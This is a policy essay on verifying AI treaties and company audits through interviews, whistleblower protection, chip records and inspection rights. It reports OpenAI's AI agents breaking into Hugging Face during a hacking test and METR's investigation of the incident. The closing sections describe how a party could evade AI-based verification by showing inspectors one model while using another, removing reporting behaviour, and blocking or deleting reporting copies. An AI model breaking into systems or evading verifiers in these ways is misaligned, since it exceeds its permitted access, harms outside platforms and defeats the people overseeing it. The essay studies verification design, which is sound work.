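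Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies at the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

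AAL-3 auditors could interview everyone relevant, examine any decision and keep watching for years. But Brundage and colleagues say that in very high-stakes situations, such an audit would not be relied on by a very sceptical party who believes the company "would exploit any opportunity to cut corners or deceive auditors". An AAL-3 audit assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, and a sceptic might doubt both. If engineers had altered the system that records how the company uses its chips, the false records could match the staff's rehearsed answers.

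The right to interview all relevant staff doesn't help auditors find a secret team that the company has left out of its personnel files, unless they have some other sign that the team exists. Brundage and colleagues recommend accounting for all of a company's computing power, which could provide such a sign. If a large group of chips was busy for six weeks and no listed project used them, the auditors could ask the technicians who ran those machines which team they were working for.

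AAL-4 is meant to give "treaty-grade" confidence, even about a company that puts great resources into cheating. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need it for an agreement between the United States and China, and possibly for domestic regulation. Most of the added confidence seems to come from hardware checks and records that reveal tampering, rather than from interviews. But the proposal also includes rewards for whistleblowers who report stolen or unaccounted-for computing power. A technician could earn one by reporting a room full of undeclared chips, without knowing what they were computing or whether it broke any rule. Such rewards would suit a project divided so that few people understand the whole violation.

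Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite auditing standards as precedents, but those standards seem to support a weaker response. An accountant who can't get enough evidence normally gives a qualified opinion or declines to give one, rather than concluding that the accounts are false. This is enough to make most companies cooperate, because investors and lenders want a clean opinion. A company that had more to gain from a secret project than from its investors' approval might accept the bad report.

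### Who chose the people that auditors met?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then let a contractor from Redwood Research and two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator, work at its offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three asked to speak with the researchers investigating the incident and talked in some depth with nine. In describing this arrangement, METR doesn't specify whether it or OpenAI picked the nine.

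This may not have mattered much for METR's purposes. METR wanted to know what the agents had done and how they had reasoned, and it had about 1,300 records of their work and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. The researchers mainly helped it understand how OpenAI had put the data together. If a researcher had misdescribed an agent's behaviour, METR could have checked the description against the agent's record.

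OpenAI controlled which records METR saw, however, much as a government controls a roster. It first supplied about 285 records, found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. METR verified that these covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. It could not run the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

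OpenAI also set the period under investigation, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. These didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or whether its own investigation was sound. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR reported that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The choice of witnesses would have mattered far more if METR had been investigating whether managers had ignored a warning. Nine researchers picked by the company might have known nothing about the warning, and it might not have appeared in the agents' records.

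METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledges that this worry affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

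An earlier review at OpenAI relied much more on testimony. After the board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with former board members and executives. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the lawyers spoke to the right people.

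In July 2026, just before it agreed to investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR set out what independent investigators would need to find the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, its list includes complete records, the ability to run every model involved, and interviews with staff. It would also help to specify that investigators choose whom they interview and may speak to former staff.

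A case at the Chinese company Huawei shows how insiders can add to technical evidence that a company doesn't control. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reports that a group called HonestAGI compared one of Huawei's published models with one from Alibaba and found a correlation of 0.927 between their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Similar models usually have a correlation of no more than 0.7. Someone who claimed to work at Huawei then published an account alleging that one team had repeatedly copied competitors' models and tried to disguise the copying. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source work. The account may be false, but anyone could test part of it on the published model without Huawei's permission or knowing who wrote it.

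### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report dangers. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the July 2025 version of the bill covered risks of more than 100 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths or injuries to 50. But its special whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would cover a safety researcher but might not cover a technician who noticed a room of undeclared chips. The law also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

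The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. If an employer punishes someone who has reported, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Since August 2026 this protection has extended to people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

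US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports about security vulnerabilities and specific threats to public health and safety, whether employees made them internally or to the government. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, along with double back pay, compensation and legal costs. "Silicon Sentinels", a law review article by Jason Green-Lowe and colleagues, proposes protecting outside auditors too, and covering disclosures about critical harm even when nobody has broken a law. Covering legal conduct would matter because a dangerous decision about AI may not break any law.

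None of these measures creates a reward like the SEC's. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, but that would work only if the penalty were large. California's law caps its fines at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would get at most $100,000 to $300,000 for each one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reports that Meta hired one of Apple's AI managers for tens of millions of dollars a year. Few people with that much to lose would report for the money, though a junior technician might.

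High pay and company shares also give an employer power over people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and could threaten to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage staff from contacting regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such contact, so staff could turn to an authority outside the company.

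These laws mostly protect people who report to their own employer or government. An American engineer who told a foreign or international inspector about a secret training run would need different protection, and she might be committing a crime if the project was classified. A treaty could require each government to make such reports legal, but a government that was hiding a violation would have a strong incentive to break that promise.

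### When does a company audit become high-stakes?

Outside audits may soon become routine. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that. The commitment is voluntary, and auditors hired by the companies they audit risk becoming dependent on their clients, as in factory audits. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

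The stakes depend more on what the auditors are checking than on the size of the company. An audit of whether staff completed their safety training has low stakes, because a manager would gain little by hiding a few missed courses and the company could fix the problem later. An audit of whether the same company has secretly trained a model above an agreed limit could have very high stakes. The company might gain a lead over its competitors worth more than any likely fine, and nobody could undo the training. If someone stole the finished model, the company's safeguards would no longer restrict its use.

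Many important audits will fall between these two. Suppose a company has promised to delay a model's release until it passes a safety test, and each month of delay costs it $500 million in sales. An engineer who knows that the test went badly could cost the company a great deal by telling the auditors, so it would have good reason to keep the result within a small group and send someone else to the interview. But it couldn't stop her from joining a competitor the following month, and AI companies recruit from each other so often that a secret team might not stay together for long. Auditors should probably expect the company to choose its witnesses carefully, but not to be able to enforce silence the way a government can.

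That could change if a government shared the company's interest in secrecy. It might want the forbidden model for its own military or intelligence agencies, or fear that a public violation would help a rival. It could then classify the project, vet the staff, and prosecute anyone who spoke about it, even after leaving the company. The auditors might keep their contract and their right to interview employees, but the courts and police that had protected those employees would now help keep them quiet.

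## Safeguards and what each one can repair

A right to interview employees is worth little without further safeguards when courts and police help keep them quiet. Most proposed safeguards weaken only part of the inspected party's control over witnesses. A private room, for example, keeps the minder out of the interview, but it doesn't give inspectors access to an engineer the government has left off the witness list.

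| What the inspected party controls | Safeguards | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told | Showing staff the declarations about their own work; chip records | Exposure of trade and military secrets | A separate team whose work touches nothing that listed staff know |
| Who is listed | Checks against publications, team sizes, suppliers and former staff | Tracking of private individuals | Recruits with no public record |
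| Who is produced | Random choice by the verifier; visits by all relevant staff | Lost working time | Anyone missing from the roster |
| Who sits in the room | Private interviews in a building that the verifier secures | Opportunities for espionage and pressure on staff | Rehearsal, loyalty and fear of later punishment |
| What happens afterwards | Visits of equal length, interviews abroad, asylum, rewards, penalties for retaliation | False claims and the loss of skilled staff | Secret punishment, and relatives left behind |

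### Letting the verifier choose

The verifier draws 100 names at random from the roster on the morning of its visit, so the government can't choose to send its most reliable staff and has only hours to coach the people it must produce. An honest laboratory loses a little working time.

The government can still claim that someone is ill or abroad. If 5% of staff are away on an ordinary day, a draw of 100 people should produce about five absences, and fifteen would look suspicious. But if only 20 of the laboratory's 1,000 staff know about a violation, the draw will include about two of them. Withholding both would raise the absences from about five to seven, which could easily happen by chance. The verifier therefore has to interview every absent person later, and the treaty has to set a deadline for producing them.

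A purely random draw also wastes interviews when people in some jobs know more than people in others. Baker and colleagues list the people who would probably know about each kind of violation. For example, the staff who manage a declared computing cluster could notice if a laboratory secretly used it.

Suppose all 20 insiders who know about the violation are among the laboratory's 50 cluster technicians, and each has a 10% chance of revealing something in an interview. Interviewing 100 staff at random would detect the violation 18% of the time, while interviewing the 50 technicians would detect it 88% of the time. The verifier should keep some random interviews, because a government that knows which jobs the verifier targets can give the secret work to people in other jobs.

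### Checking the list

No method of drawing names from a roster can reach people the government left off it. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to check the roster: looking at publications and social media, testing whether the people listed have the knowledge their supposed jobs require, and comparing the staff count with the usual number for such work. The knowledge test is for catching impostors, and the other two checks can also reveal missing people.

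Team sizes vary so much that they can reveal only a large gap in a list of staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts 199 authors on the paper for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5. A verifier given 200 names couldn't tell whether the laboratory was efficient or had hidden another 270 people.

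Publications can reveal more, sometimes when they stop appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists no longer published on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This clue would be weaker for AI, because companies often withhold research for commercial reasons.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict some research. The treaty would also let a treaty body monitor where people who used to do that research now work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models.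 A verifier could keep its own list of that many people and ask about anyone who disappeared from ordinary employment.

The draft's precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work from 1994. Those scientists got grants, whereas AI researchers might get only surveillance. *Article IX*, the version of the research rules on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have researchers' "whereabouts" monitored. A government could use those location records to find out which of its engineers had been near the verifier's office. It could also get around the list of monitored researchers by training newcomers, since Scher and colleagues estimate that millions of people already have basic technical knowledge of AI.

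Former staff and suppliers are witnesses whom the inspected party does not employ. Former staff may know who used to work in a team that has since vanished from the roster, but, like the Iraqi scientists living abroad, they may have left too early to know about recent work. Suppliers are more likely to have recent information. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the state might have to tell one of them about the project. But suppliers may keep quiet, as the French company that supplied Dimona's plutonium plant did, so a verifier would need to offer their staff protection too.

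### A building near the office

Baker and colleagues' scheme deals with several kinds of control at once. They point out that encrypted messaging doesn't protect an employee if her computer is compromised or a camera is filming her as she types, so they propose that she talk to the verifier in person, in a building the verifier has physically secured, perhaps a small office near her workplace.

If only people with something to report went to interviews, the inspected party could identify them by watching who attended. The treaty would therefore require it to send all relevant employees at regular intervals, and every interview would last equally long. An engineer who reported a secret training run would leave after an hour, as would a colleague who had nothing to report.

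During the visit she can check what her employer has declared about her own work. The employer loads the information, such as training code or a record of which projects used which chips, onto a computer. Representatives of the employer and the verifier supervise her, but neither can see the screen or keyboard, so the verifier doesn't see the employer's secrets and the employer doesn't see which entries she reads closely. The verifier takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint it can use to check whether the employer has made the same declaration elsewhere.

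She can then tell the verifier privately whether the declaration is right, even if she doesn't know that anyone has broken the treaty.

The scheme seems practical for a laboratory. If 1,000 employees each spent an hour there every three months, the visits would take 4,000 hours a year, about as much as two full-time jobs. Ten interviewers who each saw six people a day could finish a round in 17 working days. But at a chip manufacturer with 100,000 employees, the visits would take as much time as 200 full-time jobs. Baker and colleagues propose mainly sending the most relevant staff, and letting people whom the state doesn't watch closely use anonymous internet channels.

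Equal visits hide who talked, but an inspection soon after a tip could still expose the informant. The verifier could make inspections a less reliable sign that someone has reported, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend, but delaying its response to a real tip might let a short training run finish first.

The employer can also question its staff after their interviews. Baker and colleagues even rely on this to restrain the verifier. The two sides would agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, and the employer could learn from its staff if an interviewer pressed them for trade secrets. But an employer that may ask employees whether they were pressured can easily ask what they told the interviewer. It would probably be safer for employees to complain to a third party that both sides trust.

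Baker and colleagues concede that compartmentalisation and loyalty might still defeat the whole scheme. The 20 people on a secret project could visit every three months and confirm a false declaration, and any who weren't on the roster wouldn't have to visit at all.

### Leaving the country

A secure building protects an employee during an interview, but her government can still punish her once she goes home. Resolution 1441 offered Iraqi scientists interviews abroad for this reason. The whistleblower article in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes further, covering employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, along with relatives and close associates who help them or whom the disclosure puts at risk. Governments that joined would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, issue travel documents and coordinate their safe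 transit.

As precedents for some of these safeguards, Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. They think governments might need to supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention so that reporting an AI violation clearly qualifies someone for asylum.

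Asylum helps only people who can leave. A government can hold the passports of everyone on a secret project, and asking to travel would expose an informant if nobody else asked. The treaty could make travel routine by sending all listed staff and their families to a neutral country every year. For 1,000 employees with two relatives each, this would cost $9 million a year at $3,000 per person, a small sum for a leading AI company. But even an honest government would worry that a rival would use the trips to recruit its engineers. The trips also wouldn't help anyone whom a government had left off the list.

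The draft also makes retaliation a violation in its own right. It forbids dismissal, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and travel bans, among other things, and cancels any contract that would stop an employee from making a protected report. If the treaty's Executive Council found that a state had mistreated a whistleblower, it could require extra monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. These penalties would be most useful against visible retaliation. Regular visits might also help, because the verifier would notice if an engineer stopped coming, but it would not notice if the police had threatened her brother.

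The same draft would also let a researcher's home state oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct", which could undo much of this protection. Scher repeats the suggestion in his 2026 catalogue of verification mechanisms. The home state's observer would in effect be a minder. The concern about misconduct is fair, but a sealed recording would address it better if an agreed third party kept it and opened it only after a complaint. If the witness or his government held the recording, it could intimidate him much as the tapes did in Iraq.

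Rewards are politically harder to introduce than protection. Scher points to the SEC's programme, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But the draft treaty sets no payments, and according to its commentary, governments might see rewards as paying citizens to betray their countries. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that the verifier can confirm independently, to reduce false claims. That seems sensible, but an engineer would have to take the risk of reporting before knowing whether she would be paid.

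### Orders, signatures and stings

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms for checking that states are not secretly doing forbidden AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for stopping dangerous models or knowledge from spreading. Scher informally ranks the mechanisms within each group by their benefits and drawbacks. Among the methods for finding covert projects, whistleblowers rank first, two kinds of intelligence gathering rank second and third, and interviews rank fourth.

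National leaders could, with relatively little effort, announce that joining a covert project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. Scher cites as a precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled almost 700 pages and described illegal surveillance and plots to kill foreign leaders. Insiders may therefore reveal a great deal when their leader wants to know. But a leader who had ordered the violation could make the same announcement and privately tell the team to ignore it.

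Under another proposal, at least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could find five people who knew nothing or would lie. It might work better in an ordinary company, where employees may ask questions before signing.

In a sting operation, investigators would pose as a secret project and see which researchers agreed to join. Scher wants to catch willing participants, but stings might also produce witnesses. An engineer who receives a mysterious job offer could suspect a test and report it, so a real project would risk exposure each time it tried to recruit someone. A government could reduce that risk by recruiting only from its own military or intelligence services.

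### How visits to prisons work

Prison inspectors already have many of the rights that inspectors would need under an AI treaty. The *2002 Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* created a UN subcommittee that visits places where states detain people. Its members choose which places to visit and whom to interview. They speak to detainees in private, with a translator if needed, and may also interview anyone else they think has relevant information. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires state representatives to attend interviews.

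The Protocol also lets visitors check the list, because each state must tell them how many people the state holds, in how many places and where. A state may object to a visit only when an urgent problem, such as a natural disaster or serious disorder at the site, temporarily prevents it. Nobody may punish a person for what he tells the visitors, "whether true or false". Without those words, an official could punish a truthful prisoner by claiming he had lied.

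Protecting false statements does relatively little harm in this setting, because the Subcommittee mostly gives governments confidential recommendations. An AI treaty that paid rewards or imposed sanctions might have to let states punish deliberate lies. If so, it should probably have someone other than the accused government decide who lied.

In October 2017 the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture suspended a seven-day visit to Rwanda on the fifth day. According to a UN statement in African Eye Report's *Prevention of Torture* (2017), the authorities had obstructed access to some places and the confidentiality of some interviews, and the visitors feared reprisals against people they had met. ISHR, a human rights group that keeps a database of reprisals, reports that many detainees had told the visitors they were afraid.

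Under the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Obligations of States parties to the Optional Protocol* (2014), a suspended visit can resume once the state gives assurances and backs them with practical measures. That did not happen in Rwanda. The Subcommittee reported that it ended its visit there in June 2018 because the government had not cooperated. Rwanda called the accusation "untrue, unfounded and in bad faith", according to The EastAfrican's *UN anti-torture team cancels Rwanda visit, again*.

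According to ISHR, the Rwanda visit was the first the Subcommittee had ended in 11 years and more than 60 country visits. The Express Tribune's *UN anti-torture panel suspends Rwanda trip over 'obstructions'* (2017) reports that it was the third suspension. The first two countries, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, later let the visitors return. States can therefore tolerate private interviews with people they didn't choose, at least where the visitors can't impose penalties. But completing a visit doesn't prove that prisoners spoke freely, since they stay in the state's custody afterwards.

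Prisoners also differ from the witnesses an AI treaty would need. A prisoner beaten by guards has a reason to tell someone, while an engineer on a secret project may believe in it and could lose her career by talking. A state usually has to keep its prisoners somewhere that relatives, lawyers or other inmates know about, but people outside a secret laboratory may not know that its staff exist.

Suspending the visit protected other Rwandan detainees from a risk the visitors couldn't control, and it avoided a report that might have made the prisons look properly inspected. But under an AI treaty, a violator might want the inspectors to leave, because it could finish a training run while diplomats negotiated their return.

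### What should follow a refusal?

A treaty could require a state that refuses an interview to shut down a cluster of chips until it produces the witness. The verifier wouldn't have to decide whether the state was hiding a violation or protecting a military secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty already has a similar rule for technical monitoring. If the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

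This is more useful than inferring guilt, because honest states refuse inspections too. In 2022 officials in two Australian states kept the Subcommittee out of some sites, and it ended its visit the following year. Few people would take the refusal as proof of widespread torture there. A temporary shutdown would still be expensive for an honest state, so the treaty would need a quick way to settle disputes. A state with a secret cluster could also accept the loss of a declared one.

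Once the Executive Council authorises an inspection of a suspicious site, the draft gives the state 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from other countries may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. They might find an engineer whom the state had left off its roster. But the Council must authorise each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. In the web version, *Article X*, a majority of the Council is enough to authorise an inspection.

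Even a strong right may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that states tend not to demand such inspections when the violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

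A treaty could use similar triggers for witnesses, such as an interview that is a week overdue or a group of workers whom the roster doesn't explain. If ten honest laboratories each had a 5% chance of setting off a trigger every three months, false alarms would lead to about two unnecessary inspections a year. That would be tolerable under the draft, which would allow up to 20 inspections a year in each country, but it would use up most of the allowance under a treaty that allowed only three inspections.

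### What an honest government has to fear

A government that complies with the treaty has reasons to dislike many of these safeguards. The staff-visit scheme would regularly leave its best engineers alone with foreign officials, who could try to recruit them, threaten them or ask about military projects. Baker and colleagues would let employees share only high-level descriptions of possible violations and information that helps inspectors follow them up. They would forbid employees to hand over models, data or code except through a system that keeps the material confidential.

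The tightest restriction would let each employee answer only yes or no when asked whether a declaration is true. This would protect secrets well, but the answers would be hard to use. If 1% of 1,000 staff said no by mistake or to annoy their manager, there would be about ten false alarms. Twenty insiders who knew the declaration was false, each with a 5% chance of answering honestly, would add about one real alarm. The verifier couldn't tell from a total of eleven whether any of the alarms were real, so it would need at least enough detail to know which cluster or month to examine.

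False accusations would also worry honest governments, and experiments suggest that protecting whistleblowers can encourage such accusations. A verifier can reduce the harm by quietly checking a report against records before demanding an inspection or naming a suspect. It could also use inspectors from an international body. Baker and colleagues think a state may trust these inspectors more readily than a rival's, since a rival has more reason to steal its secrets.

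The United States and China would each have to accept any rule they wanted to impose on the other. Their negotiators would probably weaken the safeguards that most threaten the secrecy of their own laboratories. Private interviews and unrestricted choice of witnesses might be the first they drop.

### The 1,000 staff again

The laboratory with 1,000 staff and 20 knowing insiders can illustrate what each safeguard adds, using guessed probabilities. Suppose each of the 20 has rehearsed and has only a 1% chance of revealing something when interviewed. Protection and rewards together raise this to 5%. Without regular visits, an insider has a 0.5% chance of using a reporting channel open to everyone.

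| Safeguards | Chance of detection if the 20 are on the roster | Chance if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected party picks 100 people to interview | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier picks 100 at random | 2% | 0% |
| All listed staff visit the secure building | 18% | 0% |
| All listed staff visit, with protection and rewards | 64% | 0% |
| Reporting channel open to anyone, but no visits | 10% | 10% |
| Visits, protection and rewards, plus outside evidence with a 50% chance of revealing a hidden team | 64% | 32% |

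Protection makes the largest difference for people on the roster. Visits without it give inspectors access to the insiders but give the insiders little reason to talk. If the 20 insiders are not on the roster, the first four arrangements fail completely.

An open reporting channel works less well than visits for listed staff, but it can still reach hidden staff. A treaty should therefore allow reports from anyone, not just people on an approved list. It should also require the verifier to try to publicize the channel, because the verifier can't directly contact people it doesn't know exist. In a country with strict censorship, this might mean relying on foreign broadcasts or travelers.

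Shared loyalty would lower these figures. If there were an even chance that all 20 people stayed loyal, and the average chance of each talking were still 5%, the chance that at least one talked would drop from 64% to 44%.

The 32% in the last row assumes that the verifier can make all 20 visit once it has discovered the team. It depends mostly on the outside evidence. If that evidence had a 10% chance of revealing the team, instead of 50%, the chance of detection would be about 6%, however well the treaty protected witnesses.

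### What chip records can reveal about a list

Chip records could provide such evidence, because a secret project needs computers as well as people. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a company received 50,000 AI chips, and inspectors find 40,000 in its declared data centres. The other 10,000 may be in storage or on their way to a customer. But if they are running, someone installed them and someone maintains them. If nobody on the roster did either job, the roster is incomplete. The verifier can then ask to interview the missing technicians, or question the people who delivered the chips.

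Public records are not yet good enough to rule out secret sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The chips not traced to specific companies could equip many secret sites. A treaty could improve on public records by requiring owners to declare their chips and by tracking new ones from the factory, since only a few companies make the essential parts.

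Records of chip use can also reveal people missing from the staff list. Like Brundage and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres should account for their computing time. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 43.2 million chip-hours in 180 days. If the listed staff can account for only 40 million, the verifier can ask who used the other 3.2 million.

This gap of about 7% could matter a great deal. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, 3.2 million chip-hours would provide about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, more than four times the limit for a training run in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. But the gap could also come from repairs, failed jobs and poor record-keeping. Engineers could help explain it, and the verifier could compare their explanations with maintenance records or power readings. Testimony and technical evidence are more useful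 together because the inspected party has to make false records agree with what its staff remember.

Chip records become less useful as the forbidden activity gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could act as witnesses. Research bans are even harder to check. According to Scher, around half of the innovations in two leading models needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. A small project can therefore escape both chip records and witnesses, so a verifier shouldn't count on one to work where the other fails.

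### When AI systems do the work

Automation will shrink many projects. If AI let five people do the work of the 20 insiders, the 64% chance of detection in the example would fall to 23%, and with two people to about 10%. The government could also choose the two most loyal people instead of the 20 most loyal. Scher observes that forbidden research needs both human experts and computing power until AI becomes capable enough, and after that may need only computing power.

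The people who remain may also know less. A technician who replaces broken chips can report that a building exists, but he may not know what thousands of AI agents inside it are studying. The official who gave the agents their goal may be the only person who does.

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems working as engineers could report violations, which would give the verifier new witnesses. The inspected party could not pressure an AI system by threatening its relatives or its pension. Scher thinks intensive monitoring would raise fewer legal and moral objections for AI systems than for people. A verifier with access to the system could also give it the same records many times and compare its answers, or question a copy on the verifier's own computers.

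The inspected party has much more control over an AI system than over an employee. It can divide a forbidden project into thousands of harmless-looking tasks and give each to a separate copy that has no memory of the others. It can tell the system that the work is legal and supply false documents to support the claim. If the system tries to send a report anyway, the message has to leave through a network run by the inspected party, which can block the message, delete the copy and start another with different instructions.

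A state might also show inspectors a model that reliably reports violations and do the forbidden work with one that doesn't. Removing the reporting behaviour might take only one or two trusted engineers, or the state could keep an older model that never had it.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a related proposal, in which states agree to build systems that refuse to help break treaties. In 2024, they rated its feasibility "Medium" and estimated that it would take "1–100? years" to develop. The verifier would have to confirm that the developer had used the agreed training method, perhaps by repeating part of the training, and that the system in use was the one the verifier had checked. Testing the finished system wouldn't be enough, because current tests can't reliably predict how it would behave outside tests.

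AI could also help the verifier. Scher suggests using it to review a company's code and experiment logs and to report only signs of forbidden research. Baker and colleagues note that an AI auditor's memory can be wiped afterwards, so it could see secrets a government would never show to a foreign inspector. Both sides would have to trust the auditor and the hardware it ran on, and neither could be sure the other hadn't found a way to trick it.

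Records of what AI systems did may be more useful than anything the systems report on purpose. METR relied mainly on such records to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI had selected the records. A treaty could require laboratories to preserve their models and store their logs where the laboratories couldn't alter them. Inspectors would still need chip records to find any cluster whose logs a laboratory had never declared.
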